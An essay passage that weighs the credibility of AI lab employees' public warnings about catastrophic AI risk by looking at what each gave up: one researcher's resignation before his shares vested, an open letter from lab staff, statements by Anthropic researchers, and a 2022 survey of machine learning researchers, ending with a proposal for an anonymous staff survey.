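An employee can also make a warning more credible by giving up money to make it. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested (become his to keep). "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios for its *Scoop* (2026). Axios noted that others who had resigned over safety, particularly from Google, had left after years of work, presumably with their shares already vested.

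Coxon could have waited two months, collected the shares and published the same warning. He didn't, which suggests that he felt some urgency or wanted people to believe him, and a sincere person might well have had both motives. Someone who thought AI was harmless would have lost the same shares and received only attention in return. Coxon got a great deal of attention, so we can't rule out that he did it for that reason, but he probably also made himself hard to employ at any frontier company.

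He still holds shares in OpenAI, where he worked before, so he could profit from his warning after all if fear raised the value of every AI company. But he also accused OpenAI of acting irresponsibly, which suggests that he was not trying to promote it. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, which a person who wanted only to cause a sensation would probably have left out.

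### What the letter's signers and Hubinger risked

The employees who signed the July 2026 letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, gave up much less. They requested tools for use only if a slowdown ever became necessary, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A day after the letter was published, Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed it.

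Employees are unlikely to damage their careers by signing a letter that their employer helped write. Signers also kept their shares, and a slowdown that applied to everyone would not obviously make those shares less valuable. The signatures from Meta are more informative because its leaders rarely warn of catastrophe. The signatures of employees who backed SB 1047 in 2024 are also more informative because their companies opposed the bill.

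Hubinger risked more than most signers but gave up less than Coxon. He made his admission about superintelligence shortly before a huge share offering, and he could have lost influence or even his job for it. But he did not resign, and any Anthropic shares he holds would have gained value from successful publicity. Samuel Marks, who leads an Anthropic team that works on overseeing models, took a similar risk, though he wrote that he was speaking only for himself (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns*).

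### From one person's belief to the company's

Coxon's sacrifice is evidence only of Coxon's own beliefs, because all Anthropic lost was a researcher who had been there for four months. Hubinger's risk is also evidence only of his own beliefs, unless Anthropic's leaders approved his post.

An insincere company might even hire worried researchers and let them speak, because they would give its warnings more convincingly than its executives could, and the company would get the credit. A large company that recruits people who worry about AI will also always have some who are willing to say so. We learn little from one resignation unless we know how many employees could have resigned, just as we learn little from one alarming transcript unless we know how many transcripts there were.

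Coxon is more useful as a witness. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose moderate words for the press, but that he hears "the same people express fear privately" (Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026)). His account of those conversations is more believable because he gave up money. Hubinger and Marks, who have different incentives, backed him up. This is moderate evidence that the fear extends beyond the three of them, but it doesn't show how many executives share it, or how strongly.

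A better check is a 2022 survey in which AI Impacts, a research group, asked machine learning researchers about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. Nolan reports that the typical answer was 5%, or 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of AI. Most of those researchers had no share offering to promote, so Hubinger's figure is not so extreme that only marketing could explain it.

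METR's team could run a similar survey inside Anthropic. It could ask every senior leader and a random sample of other staff for their private estimates, then publish each group's range without names. Executives could lie to METR, but its staff would also hear them discuss the danger in ordinary meetings, where pretending is harder.
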